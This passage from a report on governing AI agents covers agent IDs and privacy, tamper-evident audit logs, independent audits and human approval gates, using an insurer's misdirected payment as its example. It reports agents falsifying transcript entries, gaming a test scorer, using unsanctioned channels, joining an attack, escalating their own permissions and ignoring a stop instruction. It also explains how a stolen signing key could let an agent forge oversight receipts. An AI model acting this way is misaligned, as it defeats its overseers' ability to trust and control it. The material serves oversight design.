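Chan and colleagues warn that if agents identify their users, people may face harassment, whistleblowers may stay silent and fewer people may express unusual ideas. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that even if an ID contains no name, the times and details of an agent's activity could reveal whom it works for, and companies could track the ID from site to site as they now track cookies. South and colleagues acknowledge that the identity provider in their own design can see which services each agent visits.

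A trusted intermediary could keep the user's name from the receiving site and disclose it only when the law requires, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The identity provider could also give each site a different pseudonym. Or the user could hold a verifiable credential, a signed digital statement that its holder can reveal in part, and use it to prove that a real person is responsible for the agent without revealing who. But thieves may steal the intermediary's records, and governments may demand them. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and under what conditions.

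The objection is weak for the insurer, which already knows its policyholders. It is much stronger for an agent that looks up an illness or contacts a journalist for its user, so requiring IDs everywhere on the web would be a mistake. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed focusing any ID requirement on uses such as large financial transactions and contacting people. They would let agents without IDs keep using services, possibly at a slower rate.

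### Power over who gets an identity

If shops accept only approved agents, the payment networks will decide which companies can sell shopping agents. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard and Visa chair FIDO's payments group, while CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its group on agent authentication. These companies have the expertise and the customers to make a standard work, but Google and OpenAI also sell agents, and their competitors will have to meet the standard. An issuer could also rank users, and Chan and colleagues warn that a service might wrongly refuse people because data about them merely correlates with fraud.

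Kroehl argues that whoever sets the admission rules can apply them arbitrarily and in private. He proposes publishing the rules and the evidence so that anyone can repeat the calculation. This could expose an issuer that broke its own rules, but it wouldn't help an agent that the rules unfairly excluded. One organisation still runs MolTrust's registry.

A scheme for deciding which agents receivers should trust has to reject some, which gives somebody the power to exclude agents. Receivers can reduce that power by accepting credentials from several issuers. Web Bot Auth largely avoids the problem because an operator can publish a key without asking an approval body, but for the same reason, having a key is no evidence that an agent is trustworthy.

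### Agents that never register

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run an agent on it at home. No AI provider can then give the agent an ID, but whoever receives the agent's requests can still require one. For example, a bank can refuse a large transfer that arrives without a valid credential, whatever model the agent uses.

That rule could also shut out honest people who run their own agents, or force them to use a large provider. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for them, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. South and colleagues say their delegation scheme would work for such agents too.

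Agents that pretend to be people are harder to deal with. Chan and colleagues say that CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep programs out, are unreliable. They suggest giving agents a separate channel, with faster access as an incentive for operators to use it. In January 2025 they warned that this might be urgent because agents could soon be able to use websites built for people.

Most requests on the web carry no signature, so a site can't treat a request as suspicious just because it is unsigned. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is a program or a person. To exclude every unregistered agent, a site would have to make its human visitors prove that they are human, which would extend the loss of privacy to people who have never used an agent. Identity checks can therefore protect a bank transfer, but they can't keep unregistered agents off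 the open web without an unacceptable loss of privacy.

### One person with thousands of agents

In a Sybil attack, one person creates many false identities to overwhelm or deceive a system. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from multiple fake accounts. Agents would make such schemes easier, because each account could behave differently. Under the Web Bot Auth draft, anything after a question mark in an agent's address does not count towards its identity, so an operator cannot create unlimited identities by varying that part. The operator can still create more identities by setting up more addresses.

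The usual remedy is to count the people responsible rather than the agents. Suppose a fraudster runs 1,000 agents to work out the insurer's pricing formula. A limit of 10 quotes an hour would let him get 10,000 an hour if it applied to each agent, but only 10 if it applied to the person behind them.

False identities can also distort a scheme's own governance, for example by making it appear that many independent organisations support a rule. Kroehl would count support only after a waiting period, and only if it came from enough separate groups and no participant or group accounted for more than a set share. He would judge whether groups are separate by who has endorsed whom. MolTrust has published this plan only at the roadmap level.

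Counting people fails if they lend out their identities. Chan and colleagues compare this to buying alcohol for minors, and they doubt that anyone could reliably prevent it. If the fraudster pays 100 people to use their IDs, he can get 1,000 quotes an hour. That is only a tenth of the number he could get before, and the insurer now has 100 names to investigate.

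## Keeping records that hold up as evidence

Suppose the policyholder with the damaged roof complains that his $8,400 never arrived. The insurer can name the agent that made the payment and the manager who assigned the task, but it may not know where the money went or why. A judge or auditor will also want to check the insurer's answer independently. They can do that only if somebody recorded the payment properly when it happened.

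### What one entry must contain

Each consequential action needs its own entry in the audit trail. The entry for the roof payment might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry for the roof payment |
|---|---|
| Agent | Payment sub-agent, copy 7316, started by claims agent, copy 2204 |
| Model version | Exact version of the language model, with the agent's instructions and settings |
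| Principal | The insurer, through the claims manager who assigned the task |
| Authority | Token for one payment of $8,400 on the roof claim |
| Input | Claim number, policy number and amount, with a link to the claims agent's entry for the invoice |
| Tool call | Pay $8,400 to the account ending in 742 |
| Result | The bank accepted the payment and returned a reference number |
| Approval | None; company rule 6 lets agents make payments under $10,000 |
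| Time | 3 June 2026, 10:14:32 UTC |

An investigator needs the model version to tell whether the trouble began when the insurer switched to a new model. She also needs a record of what the agent was authorized to do, to tell whether it exceeded its limits or the limits were too loose.

The approval field needs an entry even when nobody approved the action. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a hypothetical agent that raises its own permissions for 30 minutes. Auditors find one log line giving a reason, "Permission temporarily elevated to complete task", but no ticket or human approval. If the field is blank, an auditor can't tell whether the action needed no approval or somebody skipped a required one, so the entry should cite the rule that applied.

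SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* has a similar list but adds the tools the agent could have used and where its output went next. Knowing where the output went would help the insurer find any other agents that copied the same bank details.

AgentBound, the checking system that Kaul and colleagues propose, issues a signed receipt for each action. The receipt records which version of the owner's rules the system applied, so an auditor can repeat the check later and see whether it gives the same answer, even if the insurer has since rewritten its rules.

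### Three records of the same payment

The agent's own account of its work is its transcript, or a summary it writes at the end of the task. If the summary reads "Paid the policyholder $8,400", that proves only that the model produced those words. Language models sometimes report work they have not done. An agent that has read a forged document may also repeat the document's false claims.

The deployer's log is better evidence. The insurer can send every request to an outside system through a gateway, a program it controls, and record what left the company, which agent sent it, under which token and for which account. However, the insurer owns the log and may have an interest in hiding a mistake, so the policyholder has little reason to accept the log without other evidence.

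The receiving system's log, in this case the bank's, records what arrived and what the bank did with it. Neither the agent nor the insurer can normally edit this log, so it is the strongest evidence of where the money went. It doesn't record the insurer's reasons for the payment.

An investigator learns most by comparing the agent's summary, the insurer's log and the bank's log. Suppose the policyholder's account ends in 301. If the agent's summary gives that account but both logs show 742, the error arose inside the insurer. If the insurer's log shows 301 and the bank's shows 742, either something changed the request on its way or one of the logs is wrong. If the bank has a payment that is missing from the insurer's log, some agent has bypassed the gateway. Two agents may pay the same amount in the same second, so the insurer and the bank should store the same reference number for each request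 to match entries reliably.

### How hash chaining reveals later changes

An accomplice at the insurer could try to hide the theft by changing 742 to 301 in the insurer's log. Hash chaining makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns data into a digest, or hash, like the one in a signed web request. In a chained log, each entry's hash covers both the previous entry's hash and the new content:

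hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ mₙ)

Here mₙ is the content of entry n, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".

In a toy version, a log computes each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the number in the new entry, and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 000.

| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 shows account 301 |
|---|---|---|---|
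| 1 | Manager assigns claim 518 | 518 | 518 |
| 2 | Agent pays account 742 | 368 | 927 |
| 3 | Agent closes claim 518 | 094 | 007 |

If the accomplice changes only the account number, anyone who recalculates entry 2 gets 927 instead of the stored 368. If he replaces that hash too, entry 3 no longer matches, because its stored hash of 094 depends on 368. He would have to rewrite every later entry, and the log would then end with the hash 007.

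If he rewrites the chain, it will be consistent, so nobody could catch him from the log alone. The insurer therefore needs to send the latest hash every hour or so to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. An auditor who holds 094 will notice if the log ends in 007. She will also notice if somebody deletes entry 3, even though the shorter chain would have no internal errors.

The toy rule is easy to cheat, since account 1742 would also give entry 2 a hash of 368. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find different content with the same hash.

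Chaining cannot detect an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it, or an action that nobody recorded. If the log showed account 301 from the start, while the money went to account 742, the hashes would be 518, 927 and 007, and every check would pass. The insurer would discover either problem only by comparing its log with the bank's.

### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent that writes its own log can leave things out or get them wrong, and hash chaining will then preserve the errors. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face found falsified entries in more than 7% of the agent transcripts they examined, but did not see agents successfully alter the source records.

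The gateway should therefore do the recording, and the agent should have no credential that can open the log. The gateway needs permission only to add entries, not to change or delete them. The log should also be on a different machine from the agent. IBM's *They stole… what?* warns that intruders can delete or tamper with evidence on a computer they have broken into, and an agent with broad access to the machine it runs on could do the same.

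For this reason, Kaul and colleagues treat the software that runs the agent as untrusted. Both the agent and the separate AgentBound service sign each receipt, which goes into a log that only accepts additions. The design depends on the service's signing key staying secret. If an agent found the key, it could sign receipts for checks that never took place.

A recorder can also fail without anyone noticing, as Oswal and Cadeddu's verifier did for fifty days. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that three US agencies now advise developers to confirm that logging works before restarting agents after an incident. The insurer could test its recorder every day by sending a harmless request through the gateway and checking that the recorder logs it.

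### Evidence that nobody collected

On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents. More than 400 people took part, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and many of the problems they raised stemmed from missing records.

Robert Saul leads the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers respond to security incidents. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, told the workshop that customers lacked logs of prompts and outputs, histories of model versions, and traces of agents' decisions. He said such evidence does not exist unless a company collects it before an incident. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike similarly warns that AI infrastructure is short-lived and often unlogged. When a copy of an agent runs for two minutes and the platform then deletes its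 workspace, any log stored there is deleted too.

Perry's company sells security services, so it benefits from such warnings. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University reached a related conclusion by comparing AI with aviation and cybersecurity. She found that people who document AI incidents often rely on second-hand accounts and lack basic information about the systems involved.

Even a careful company may not hold all the evidence. ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, reports that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the technical records. The insurer may know which model it asked for but not the exact version the provider ran on 3 June. Workshop participants wanted contracts to include commitments to preserve evidence. They also wanted common formats for documenting incidents, which would make it easier to combine the insurer's records with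 the bank's.

NIST has not yet settled this question. In March, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. After the workshop, it planned to examine whether its log management guide should cover events in a model's lifecycle, the origin of data and forensic evidence. MeriTalk notes that the plan sets no deadlines.

The insurer can meanwhile follow Saul's advice to rehearse. It could pick an old payment at random and ask someone outside the claims department to reconstruct it from the records alone. Any question she can't answer points to a missing field or a log deleted too soon.

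### Why a complete record may not explain the action

Engineers usually investigate a software fault by reproducing it. This is harder with an agent because a language model may give different outputs under similar conditions. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security vendor, told the workshop that investigations fail without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. For the roof claim, the envelope would have to include the model's version and settings, the agent's instructions, and every document and tool response the agent received.

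The model also has to remain available. The US agencies advise developers to preserve a model's trained weights and the environment in which the agent ran, as far as an investigation needs them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved. A deployer such as the insurer usually rents its model, so it depends on the provider to preserve the weights. AgentBound's receipts don't solve this problem, because they let an auditor repeat the permission check but not the agent's choice.

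Investigators can run an experiment if they have the model and the inputs. Suppose the claims agent chooses account 742 in 30 of 100 repeat runs, and in none of 100 runs after investigators delete one sentence from the invoice. That would be strong evidence that the sentence can cause the error. It would not prove what happened on 3 June, but it would give the insurer enough reason to search other invoices for the same sentence.

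Reading the agent's stated reasoning is a quicker way to explain its decisions, but a less reliable one. ISACA wants logs to include the inputs to each decision, the path the agent took and the alternatives it rejected. Workshop participants similarly asked for records of what happens in an agent's reasoning. The claims agent's transcript might read, "The policyholder has changed banks, so I will use the new account." The model would have generated that sentence in the same way as its other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what determined the choice. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) lists unobservable reasons for decisions among the problems that existing incident frameworks do not adequately address.

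An agent's stated reasoning is still worth keeping because investigators can test it. In the Hugging Face case, investigators read the agents' reasoning to find out why they had joined the attack. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason was to learn how the software that scored their test worked. At the insurer, an investigator could check whether the policyholder had changed banks. The insurer should label the reasoning as the agent's account so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding.

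### Privacy, cost and how long to keep records

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a claim also contains bank details, home addresses and perhaps medical reports. A thief who broke into the insurer's log might find more there than in any single customer file. Participants at NIST's workshop recognised that preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators can conflict with protecting the sensitive information in them.

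Hashing can reduce this problem. The insurer can put a hash of the invoice in the chain and store the invoice separately, where fewer people can open it. It can later delete the invoice without breaking the chain. If the roofer produces his own copy of the file, the hash will show whether it is identical. Short items such as account numbers need a long random number added before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash every possible account number until one matched.

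Cost is a weaker objection for a company like the insurer. If each of its 100,000 daily actions produced a megabyte of records, that would be 100 gigabytes a day, or about 36 terabytes a year, which fits on a few large hard drives. Protecting and searching the records would cost more than the drives. Logging every file that an agent opens can add many more records, since IBM notes that copying tens of thousands of files can create tens of thousands of entries. Operating systems such as Windows often switch this logging off by default because it uses storage and slows the machine, so the insurer has to check that it is on for the files that matter.

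Records are useless if the company deletes them before it discovers the incident. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May 2026, according to Greenblatt, so by the time of the July attack, a log that went back only 30 days would have been missing the first use of the boards. Saul recommends keeping records for at least the average time it takes to detect an incident. That minimum seems too short, because many incidents take longer than average to detect, and their records would already be deleted. IBM advises keeping ordinary computer logs for at least 90 days.

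Even 90 days may be too short for the insurer, since a policyholder might first notice a changed bank account when he renews his policy a year later. The nine-field entries are small, so the insurer can keep them for as long as anyone could bring a legal claim over the payment. It can delete prompts and documents sooner to protect customers' privacy, except where a customer has complained. Once the policyholder reports his missing $8,400, the insurer should stop deleting any records connected with the roof claim and ask the bank and the model provider to do the same.

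## Having independent auditors check developers and deployers

The insurer's own staff could use these records to trace the missing $8,400, but an employee who finds a fault may have to report her own manager. An outside auditor is more convincing if she can see what she needs and publish what she finds. The kind of audit also matters, because people use "audit" for at least four different jobs.

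### Four jobs called auditing

| Job | Question it can answer | Access the auditor needs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance check | Does the company do what a stated standard requires? | Policies, the register of agents, logs, staff | The company meets a weak standard |
| Behavioural test | What does the agent do in these situations? | The agent, with its real instructions and tools, in a safe copy of the system | Real work differs from the test |
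| Review of internal safeguards | Would the developer's controls catch or contain a misbehaving model? | Unreleased models, monitoring systems, incident records, staff | The auditor sees how the controls should work but can't try to defeat them |
| Incident investigation | What happened, and why? | Complete records, the model involved, the people who ran it | Records are missing, or the company narrows the question |

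In a compliance check at the insurer, an auditor might pick 50 payments at random and confirm that each has a log entry, a valid token and any approval the company's rules require. The roof payment could pass even though the money went to the wrong account, because the agent had a valid token and the payment was small enough to need no approval under rule 6. A good auditor would want to report that rule 6 is too loose, but the insurer may have asked her only whether its staff and agents followed it.

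A behavioural test could catch the problem, if it is large enough. If a fraction p of an agent's actions are harmful, the chance that n tested actions include no harmful ones is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that 0.1% of the actions the insurer's agents take are harmful, as in the earlier example. An auditor who tests 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong, even though the agents take 100 harmful actions every working day. She would need to test about 3,000 to bring that chance down to 5%. These figures hold only if her invented claims resemble real ones. She also has to repeat the test whenever the insurer changes the model or gives the agents a new tool.

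Only a developer can open its internal safeguards to an auditor. In May 2026, METR published a *Frontier Risk Report* on agents that AI companies use internally. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. Someone who tested only released products could not have examined those models. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The insurer rents its model and can't conduct such a review, so it has to rely on what outsiders publish.

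An incident investigation works backwards from one event. It could establish how the roofer's invoice led the claims agent to account 742, but not how often the agents make such mistakes.

### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor's independence depends mainly on who chooses her, who pays her, who sets the scope of her work and who controls publication. If the insurer does all of this, it can hire the firm known for the most lenient audits, and that firm will want to be hired again next year. The insurer can ask the auditor to check whether tokens expire on time but not whether managers ignore alarms, and it can withhold the report if she finds something embarrassing. Even if she is honest, nobody outside the company can tell her report from a dishonest auditor's.

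The company has some good reasons to want control. A full report on its payment system could show thieves how to steal from the company, and the logs contain customers' bank details. One compromise is to let the company remove secrets from the report, while the auditor states publicly what kind of material is missing and whether it affects her conclusions. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, agreed to a similar arrangement with OpenAI in 2026.

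### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Greenblatt, from Redwood, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, from METR. They agreed on the scope on 29 July and published their report on 26 August. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but the team accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis.

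The agreement limited the team to seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI requested one of them, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. It also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The team could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would help.

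OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning in the published report, while the team's private report contained more than 100. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

For the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, selected with a simpler and broader search. Greenblatt reports that the return visits led the team to expand and revise its report significantly. An auditor who sees only the company's first selection can't know what it leaves out. The team also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but it could not run the main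 model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model, and said its own researchers couldn't access it either.

Three people could not have read all this material. Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Reading 1,300 transcripts of one million tokens (about 750,000 words) each would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The team therefore gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt acknowledges that these agents made errors the investigators missed for some time, and says the team can't rule out that the agents lied.

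Critics objected that the team was too small and that it didn't ask how training had produced the behaviour. Some argued that an investigation isn't independent if the company can redact the report, and that METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to be given access again. The redactions seem to have done little damage in this case, if the investigators' statement is right. The dependence on goodwill is a more serious problem, and it puts pressure on investigators even when they refuse a fee. The investigators partly concede this. They were aware that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

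METR had called for deeper investigations in July. It wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst ones or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepts that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was a narrower one.

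Some critics want a law requiring companies to admit investigators after a serious incident, as happens after air crashes. Investigators would no longer need an invitation, so they could write a harsh report without worrying about losing access.

### Audit duties in US law

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's safety requirements. The duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The insurer is not one of them, so the law doesn't require anyone to audit its agents, though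 it may well require an audit of the company that trained their model.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can forbid her to copy documents and can make her read them on its premises. Its terms compare with those at OpenAI as follows:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Annual audit in Illinois |
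|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | OpenAI, by agreeing to let them in | The developer, but neither may have a financial interest in the other |
| Who pays? | OpenAI paid no fee but provided free use of its models | The developer, which may not tie the fee to the result |
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | The law |
| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and describe and justify the redactions |

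DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report, so Illinois officials may find it hard to tell whether a developer has removed too much. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Levi and colleagues report penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

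A bigger weakness is that the auditor checks each developer against a safety framework that the developer wrote. The framework must cover certain subjects, including the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. But the developer decides when a model counts as dangerous and what to do about it. Although the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report any material departure from the law's requirements, a developer with an undemanding framework could still pass every year.

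Illinois will let developers follow a federal standard instead if that standard requires equivalent audits and incident reports. DLA Piper notes that federal legislators are considering independent audits in a draft bill, the "Great American AI Act".

Two California laws of 9 September 2026 set rules for auditors without requiring companies to hire them. From January 2029, the first, AB 1405, allows only auditors on a public state register to sell or conduct audits of whether AI systems comply with California law. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also records that legislators weakened a rule on independence. An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job at a company they had audited. The final version bars them from seeking a job there only during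 the audit, so an auditor could write a friendly report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risks. A state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a court case over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through this law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

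An early draft of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a provision under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators removed it, which was probably wise when nobody had agreed what a certifier should check, because a lenient certifier could have protected careless developers from lawsuits. Without the provision, companies have little legal incentive to hire the auditors that California is about to designate.

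### Audits that companies have promised

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. The accord also calls for an external auditor and oversight by the company's board. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

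The companies met administration officials again on 3 December and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they would hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could start work a month before those standards are in place. The companies would also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. The reported dates don't include one for publishing the auditors' findings, and each company hires its own auditor, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

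Some developers have also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company continuously. Evaluators who are already there when something goes wrong can ask for data before anyone deletes it, and may be able to test a model before the company shuts it down. They could also examine a model while the company can still change its training. But people who work beside the same colleagues for a year may come to see problems as those colleagues do. The evaluators' value depends on the terms of their placement. They need a written right to choose their own questions and to publish without the company's consent, and the company shouldn't be able to end their placement because it dislikes their findings.

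### Missing standards, scarce auditors and capture

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. At a committee hearing, its representative, Laura Bennett, argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards and ways to judge auditors' quality. As Citizen Portal reported, she warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. Rob Ellerveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could create the same confidence in AI.

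Ellerveld's comparison partly supports Bennett, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply. Nobody has an equivalent rule for how often a claims agent may pay the wrong account. But an auditor can check without one whether the insurer's tokens expire when its policy requires, and whether its log matches the bank's. The lack of standards is a good reason to distrust a certificate that an agent is "safe", but it doesn't justify delaying these factual checks. Auditors who do them now will also learn which measurements are useful. California's agency must convene working groups to identify standards.

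A shortage of auditors would affect some jobs more than others. Few people can judge whether a developer's safeguards would contain its most capable model. The Illinois audit needs such people, but only for the small number of companies that train models above the law's threshold. Many more companies deploy agents, and most of what they need is closer to ordinary IT auditing. An auditor who can reconcile a bank statement with a ledger can learn to match payments to tokens. AI can do some of the reading, as it did at OpenAI, but somebody still has to check its work. Using a model from a developer other than the one under investigation would be sensible.

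Auditors can also become too close to the companies they audit, a problem known as capture. Illinois and California both prevent the crudest form of capture by forbidding fees that depend on the audit's result, but a firm that wants the same client next year still has a reason to be lenient. The state could instead choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois can already charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, which is part of what this would require. A state agency can be captured too, but a company would find it harder to replace an auditor it didn't choose.

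Graded levels of assurance would help with both the shortage and the missing standards. Accountants already distinguish a full audit from a review, which involves less work and supports a weaker conclusion. An earlier version of California's SB 813, which the State Assembly analysed, would have created two sets of standards for AI. The minimum set concerned whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced set whether it substantially exceeded them and reflected emerging best practice. Legislators later dropped the commission that was to write the standards.

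For agents, it would be more useful to grade an audit by what the auditor was able to do. At the lowest level, she might read the insurer's policies and interview staff. At the next, she would compare a random sample of payments with the bank's records. At the highest, she would send forged invoices to a copy of the live system without warning the claims department. Companies could start with the lowest level while auditors gain experience, although many would stop there and advertise themselves as "audited". A regulator could prevent this by requiring a higher level for agents that move money or change bank details, and making companies publish the level alongside the result so that policyholders know whether the auditor tried to make an agent pay the wrong person or only read the policy forbidding it.

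## Deciding which actions a person must approve

An audit can show that the insurer paid the wrong account, but by then the money has usually gone. To stop such a payment, the insurer can set up an approval gate, where an action waits until a person allows it. Its staff can't approve everything that 400 agents do, so the insurer has to choose which actions will wait. It also needs to know how often the person at the gate will refuse a bad action.

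### Four ways to involve a person

A person can make the decision and leave only the preparation to the agent, as when the claims manager changes a policyholder's bank details herself. A person can approve each action, so that an agent proposes to cancel a policy and then waits for approval. A person can watch the agent work and interrupt it. A person can also review the work afterwards, for example by reading 50 of yesterday's letters to customers.

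Writers define the common names for these arrangements differently. Mondaq reports that Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey described three at a London conference in September 2026. A human "in command" approves every binding action, a human "in the loop" can redirect the agent while it works, and a human "on the loop" supervises and steps in when needed. Other writers use "in the loop" to mean that a person approves each action. A company that promises a human in the loop should therefore state what that person does.

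Companies can combine these arrangements within one task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that developers who use coding agents already do so by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result.

Watching an agent helps only if the person can interrupt it in time. A developer can stop a coding agent halfway through a task and restore the old files, but an instant payment goes through before a supervisor has read it. Reviewing actions afterwards depends on good records, because the agent's own report may be inaccurate, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out.

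### Where to put the gates

The insurer can sort its agents' actions by asking four questions about each kind:

1. Can the insurer undo it, and how soon? Staff can reinstate a cancelled policy in minutes, but that won't help a customer whose house burned down in between.
2. How much harm could a mistake do, counting repetition? An agent that wrongly deducts $50 from each of 5,000 claims costs customers $250,000 in a day.
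3. Is anything about it new? The agent may be paying an account for the first time, or using a tool it has never used before.
4. Does it affect anyone outside the company? Customers didn't choose the agent and may not notice its mistakes for months.

If the insurer can undo an action cheaply, the agent goes ahead and staff review a sample. If it can't, the action waits for approval when a mistake could be large, when something about the action is new, or when it could seriously harm an outsider. People keep the few actions that are too sensitive for any agent. For the insurer, the result might look like this:

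| Action | Can the insurer undo it? | Possible harm | New? | Affects outsiders? | Person's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a policy | Nothing to undo | Small | No | No | Reviews a sample |
| Pay under $10,000 to an account long on file | Often | Moderate | No | Yes | Reviews a sample |
| Pay any sum to an account added in the last 30 days | Rarely | Large | Yes | Yes | Approves |
| Cancel a policy | Partly | Very large | No | Yes | Approves |
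| Change a customer's bank details | Only until the next payment | Large | Yes | Yes | Decides |

A gate based on size alone would have let the roof payment through, because $8,400 is below the $10,000 limit in rule 6. The question about novelty would have caught it if account 742 was new to the insurer's records. Size limits should also apply to the total paid on a claim. Otherwise, a thief could get $18,000 past the gate in two payments of $9,000.

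Anthropic sorts the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a similar way. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may read files freely and edit those in the user's project, because developers can review and reverse such edits. Most other actions go to an automated check, which looks for irreversible losses, data leaving the company and changes to shared systems. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. The insurer should likewise be suspicious of any account number that an agent has inferred rather than copied from the policyholder's record.

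Like a spending limit, an approval requirement has to be part of the system that carries out the action, not an instruction to the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

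### How many reviewers the insurer needs

A reviewer who handles 195 two-minute cases a day spends 390 minutes on them. The number of reviewers is therefore:

reviewers = actions that wait × minutes per action ÷ 390

| What waits for approval | Actions a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 100,000 | 513 |
| One payment on every claim | 5,000 | 26 |
| The riskiest 1% of actions | 1,000 | 6 |

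Having people approve every action would take more reviewers than the insurer has agents. The insurer can afford six reviewers, who could check only one claim payment in five even if they checked nothing else.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That makes requiring a person's approval for about 1% of actions look realistic. However, Claude classified the actions, and almost half were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. An insurer's agents write to customers and pay them all day, and Anthropic counts sending an email to a customer as irreversible. The insurer's share of irreversible actions would therefore be much higher, and it would have to let many minor ones through without approval to keep approvals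 near 1%.

Suppose good sorting puts 80 of the day's 100 harmful actions among the 1,000 that wait for approval. The other 20 go ahead without review, so the six reviewers can stop at most 80.

### How often people refuse a bad action

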